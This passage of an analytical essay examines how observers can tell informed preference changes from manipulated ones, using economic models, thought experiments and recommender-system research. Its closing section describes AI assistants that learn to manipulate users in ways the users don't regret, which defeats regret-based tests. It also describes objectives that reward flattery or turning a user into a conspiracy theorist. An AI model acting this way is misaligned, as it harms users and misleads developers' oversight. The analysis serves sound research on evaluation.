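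Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't break such ties. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that contains someone's values and planner needs only a few more lines to work out their policy π, and a few more to turn that policy into a strange explanation, such as "values nothing and just follows π". So the strange explanations are never much longer than the shortest one that fits. Putting a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner also takes little code, so the minimiser is about as simple as the maximiser.

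They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated than the strange ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how much the digits sway each person and why they seem to matter more for chocolate than for wine.

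Nobody seriously thinks that smokers are trying to avoid cigarettes and failing every time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and which mistakes they are likely to make, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. A weak assumption is enough to rule out someone who always chooses what they want least. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest modelling people as making good use of limited time and thinking power. Finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best, so these limits wouldn't explain such a person's choices.

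It is harder to choose between two plausible explanations. Suppose a woman pays at noon for a lock on her phone, then finds a way round it at midnight. She may value sleep and make a mistake at midnight, or she may value the late-night videos and make a mistake at noon, when she is thinking about what her colleagues say about phones. Strack and Taubinsky's theorem about revised plans allows a third possibility, that she learned something in between and neither choice was a mistake. Paying for the lock is evidence of compulsion only if the noon choice is the better guide to what she values. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but her choices don't establish it.

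Varying the frame has the same problem. The method of counting consistent choosers assumes that people who choose the same option under both frames really prefer it. Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, find that choices under different frames can reveal a person's preferences and mistakes in some models of behaviour but not in others.

For example, suppose a shopper looks at only the first three products on a list and buys the one they like best. An observer who knew this could reorder the list until every pair of products had appeared together in the first three, and so recover the shopper's whole ranking. But suppose a smoker picks gum after seeing a photograph of a diseased lung and a cigarette after seeing an advertisement. The photograph may have corrected a mistake, or it may have caused one by frightening the smoker out of a pleasure worth the risk.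 The choices would be the same either way, so they cannot show which happened. A similar problem arises with nudges, which change how options are presented in order to improve people's choices. In a press release published by idw, a German science news service, Netzer says that how well nudges seem to work depends heavily on how one thinks people make decisions.

### Changed by experience, or the same all along

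People who gambled last month are more likely than others to gamble this month. Gambling may have changed them, or they may always have been keener on it. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981), the economist James Heckman calls the first possibility *state dependence* and the second *heterogeneity*, and gives accidents, employment and unemployment as areas where the same problem arises.

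Even unlimited records may not separate the two. In a hypothetical town, everyone starts with an urn containing one red ball and one white ball. Each week they draw a ball at random, gamble if it is red, and put it back with another ball of the same colour. The chance of gambling is 1/2 in the first week, 2/3 in the second for someone who gambled in the first, and 3/4 in the third for someone who gambled in both. Everyone in this town starts out identical, and gambling makes them more likely to gamble again.

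In a second town, each person's chance of gambling in any given week never changes, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the town gambles in the first week. Those who do tend to have higher chances, so their average chance of gambling the next week is 2/3. Among those who gamble in both of the first two weeks, the average chance for the third is 3/4.

In both towns, the probability of any particular record with k weeks of gambling out of n is

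k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!,

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. A record of gambling for two weeks and then staying at home, for example, has a probability of 1/12 in either town. An observer with perfect records of every resident could never tell which town had changed its people.

Other forms of state dependence are easier to detect. If only last week's gambling mattered, someone who had gambled last week but not the week before would be more likely to gamble than someone who had done the reverse. In the two towns, the order makes no difference. But such tests require assumptions about everything else that affects behaviour, and the results can change when those assumptions do. In a 1999 study of women's employment, Hyslop found that allowing unmeasured influences to carry over from year to year made fixed differences between women look much less important. *Classification error in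 dynamic discrete choice models* later found that allowing for a fairly small number of errors in recording who had a job overturned Hyslop's conclusions.

Comparing people with different experiences doesn't solve the problem either. Dorsett and Lucchino point out, in a paper on the move from school to work, that young people who spend a long time out of work differ from those who don't, so comparing their later careers mixes this difference with the effect of being out of work. Similarly, people who use a companion chatbot heavily may have preferred it to human company from the start.

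Random assignment can distinguish the two towns. Suppose a researcher sends a random half of each town to the casino in the first week and keeps the other half at home. If an assigned trip changes the urn just as a chosen one does, then in the first town 2/3 of those sent to the casino will gamble the next week, compared with 1/3 of those kept at home. In the second town, half of each group will gamble.

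Randomly assigning people to a casino trip would show only that the trip changed them. Someone who gets hooked and someone who discovers that they enjoy card games both show state dependence. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the finding that London commuters seemed to change their routes more where the Underground map was more misleading.

### The same person with a different history

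Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves her work, puts in very long hours, and developed her values herself. Beth cared more about other things until their dean secretly hired brainwashers to give her Ann's values.

Suppose that the brainwashers are so skilled that Beth ends up with all of Ann's dispositions, including apparent memories of having thought her values through. Then for any test that anyone carries out afterwards,

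P(result, given Ann's history) = P(result, given Beth's history).

The likelihood ratio is always 1, so even a thousand observations of behaviour would not help distinguish Ann from Beth. Both women would miss philosophy after eight weeks without it, be unaffected by irrelevant framing and report no regrets. Beth might be horrified to learn about the brainwashers, but Ann would be just as horrified by equally convincing false evidence that it had happened to her.

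Mele thinks the history matters in itself, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's capacity to shape her own values. If he is right, no present behaviour can settle whether her preference is legitimate.

Frankfurt, who distinguished the willing addict from the unwilling one, held that what matters is whether a person now identifies with a desire, not what caused it. This view has some merit. Nobody chooses where they start, and Ann may owe her diligence to strict parents. Beth would also suffer a real loss if someone took philosophy away from her, as Amy would if someone stopped her playing tennis.

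These points are good reasons to respect how Beth now wants to spend her time, but weaker reasons to call the change legitimate. Her friends can buy her philosophy books and still deny that her contentment justifies what the dean did. If present endorsement were enough, any influence could be made legitimate if it were thorough enough to make her endorse the result. Even an observer who agreed with Frankfurt would need to know whether Beth really endorses her work. Her saying so doesn't settle this, because it is behaviour that more than one combination of goals and mistakes can explain.

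Real conditioning is rarely so perfect. Most people with conditioned preferences behave somewhat differently from people who were persuaded, so their behaviour is evidence about their past. But when the behaviour is the same, an observer needs other evidence of the past, such as the dean's payments to the brainwashers.

### Records made at the time

In ordinary cases, the most useful record shows what a person saw, said and did as the preference changed. Suppose a man gives up meat in March. His messages might show that he read about slaughterhouses in February, argued against what he read for two weeks, and then gave in. That is better evidence of an informed change than the explanation he offers in December, since people can sincerely explain choices they never made. If the records instead showed that a delivery app moved meat dishes down its menu in January and that he ordered a little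 less meat every week, that would suggest drift.

Both things may have happened. A record can show what came before a change, but not what the man would have eaten if the menu had stayed the same. If the app had chosen at random whose menus to rearrange, its developers could at least estimate the average effect on customers.

Recording people's preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people's preferences depended on whether they were asked to choose between options, rate them or price them, and argue that measuring a preference helps to form it. A man who has to explain his diet to an interviewer every week may become more committed to it than he otherwise would. Researchers could test for this effect by interviewing a random half of participants every week and the others only at the start and end.

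### Models that separate value from impulse

Without experiments or good records, researchers can rely more on assumptions about how people behave. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person watching a stream of videos as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and reacts only to the latest video. The other is far-sighted, and the paper treats its preferences as the person's real ones.

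After each video, there is a chance p that the impulsive side starts another one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's *moreishness*. There is also a chance q that the far-sighted side still wants more. A video is worth v while the far-sighted side is interested and nothing afterwards, and each one costs W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. If the person visits at all, the averages are

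videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p).

In each formula, the first part covers the videos the person wants and the second covers those they watch after they have had enough. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| Version of the platform | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
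| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Moreish enough to cancel the benefit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that measures only how much people watch can't distinguish the second version from the third. Viewing doubles in both, although one doubles the benefit and the other halves it. If the platform keeps making its videos more moreish, viewing keeps rising until a visit is worth nothing. Beyond that point, the far-sighted side refuses to visit and viewing suddenly falls to zero. The platform in this model is trying to make people happy, but it fails because it treats what people watch as evidence of what they want.

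Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell whether a platform holds real interest or is just moreish. The platform could ask people after each session how worthwhile it was. In the version with real interest, each further video in a session adds 2 to its average benefit. In the more moreish version, sessions of about four videos are the most worthwhile on average, and those of more than ten leave people worse off than staying away. The platform could also insert a break, which gives people who are watching on impulse a chance to leave, while those who still want to watch will carry on. Counting visitors also helps, because a moreish platform may keep its visitors watching for longer while driving other people away.

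These methods depend on knowing how a break or a survey affects people, which Kleinberg and colleagues say data alone can't establish. Their model also assumes from the start that the far-sighted side is the real person, so it treats the choice that the woman with the phone lock made at noon as her real preference.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look instead at whether people come back. In their model, each visit makes another one more likely for a while. Some of this effect comes from impulse and fades quickly, and the rest comes from the value the person got and fades slowly. The increase in the rate of visits at time t after a visit is

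a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of further visits that impulse and value directly trigger, and b₁ and b₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. Most of their simulations set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1. If t is in days, about 2% of the impulsive effect is left after a day, compared with 37% of the effect of value.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that both effects can be identified from the timing of visits if they fade at different speeds and the content is varied enough. When they made the speeds equal in a simulation, their estimates of what the user valued were very poor, but improved sharply as the speeds moved apart. In other simulations, recommending items by estimated value gave the user as much value as the model allowed, while recommending by engagement gave about half as much, even when what tempted the user conflicted only slightly with what they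 valued.

These users were all simulated and followed the model exactly. The experiment that varied the speeds also used about a million visits by one user, which would take a real person visiting ten times a day 280 years. A platform could pool data from similar users, and a rougher estimate might need fewer visits. The proof also assumes that what the platform shows people doesn't depend on when they visited before. A platform that tries harder to win back people who have been away would violate this assumption.

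A more basic problem is that the mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but the researchers assume that the slow one is value. They acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction, in which people might keep returning regardless of their experience. Wanting that survives years of abstinence, as in incentive sensitisation, could produce a strong slow effect, which the method would count as value. So the method may be reasonable for comparing news articles with clickbait, but it would be a bad way to decide what a gambling site should offer.

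### Combining several patterns

Each pattern has its own weaknesses, so an observer would want to combine several. Suppose a man says he regrets using an app, gives it one star, and tells a friend he wants to quit. Suppose also that each sign is twice as likely if his use is compulsive as if it is informed.

If the signs are independent given the history, the ratios multiply:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

An observer who began with even odds should now be 89% confident that his use is compulsive. But if all three signs simply repeat what he felt on one bad evening, the second and third add nothing, and the total is

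2 × 1 × 1 = 2.

The observer should then be only 67% confident. The general rule is that each new ratio must take account of the evidence already in hand:

total ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B given A × ratio for C given A and B.

Regret and bad reviews are independent given the history if, among people with the same history, those who express regret are as likely as the others to leave bad reviews. The two will still tend to occur together across all users if compulsion makes both more likely. But if the informed users who express regret are also the ones who leave bad reviews, an observer who treats the two as separate evidence is partly counting the same thing twice.

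Patterns can also be worth more together than their separate ratios suggest. In the next table, the figures are again invented.

| | Chance if compulsive | Chance if informed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps using the app | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Wants to stop | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Wants to stop and keeps using it | 55% | 5% | 11 |

Multiplying the first two ratios gives about 2.6, but the correct ratio for the combination is 11, because most informed users who want to stop do stop.

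Researchers should therefore measure combinations of patterns directly where they can, preferably in people whose histories they know. Otherwise, it helps to choose patterns that would mislead for different reasons. One bad evening could produce both a complaint and a one-star review, but not a usage record showing six failed attempts to quit over a year.

### When a system learns to pass the test

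Behaviour that helps distinguish informed changes from manipulated ones today may stop doing so once a system benefits from producing it. Suppose developers want an AI assistant to encourage only informed changes in what its users want, so they reward it in training when users report no regret. At first, 90% of people whose preferences changed for informed reasons report no regret, compared with 45% of those whom the assistant manipulated. Reporting no regret therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of an informed change over a manipulated one. But the training also rewards manipulation that people don't regret. If the assistant gets better at this and the 45% rises to 90%, the ratio falls to 1. The developers will see regret falling and may conclude that the assistant is manipulating fewer people.

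The same could happen with the other patterns. An assistant could make people's preferences more stable by keeping them away from opposing arguments, or reduce reversals by making it awkward for them to change their minds. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform told to maximise its daily active users might do so with moreish content. One told to maximise the slow effect in their model might select whatever creates the most durable habit.

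Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the people it serves, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be much use. Under one objective, maximising people's approval in hindsight, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if it can act only once, because Bob gives his verdict after he has changed. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, which may reward flattery because people rate a reply after it has affected them.

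Another objective is to judge everything by what the person wanted at the start. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, a system with this objective will act to keep him one. It may also still change people. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he comes to hate it.

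Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximises the ratings people give at each moment will influence those people if it plans far enough ahead and if changed people would give higher ratings on average than unchanged people ever could. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to influence people gradually, but it may serve them clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

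The most cautious of the eight objectives lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider its actions at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system therefore does nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to either accept this kind of caution or judge for themselves which influence is acceptable.

Developers can make their tests harder to game by keeping them out of training and by comparing users with people the system has never influenced. For example, they could randomly give half of new customers an assistant that takes orders but never makes suggestions, then compare what the two groups want after a year. A large difference would be evidence that the suggestions influenced people, even if everyone was content. The developers could then read the conversations to see whether the assistant had given accurate reasons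 or just repeated its suggestions until people gave in.

Even a test kept out of training can lose its value if developers use it to decide what to release. If they build fifty versions of an assistant and choose the one whose users report the least regret, they may pick the version that best keeps users from noticing how it changed their preferences.
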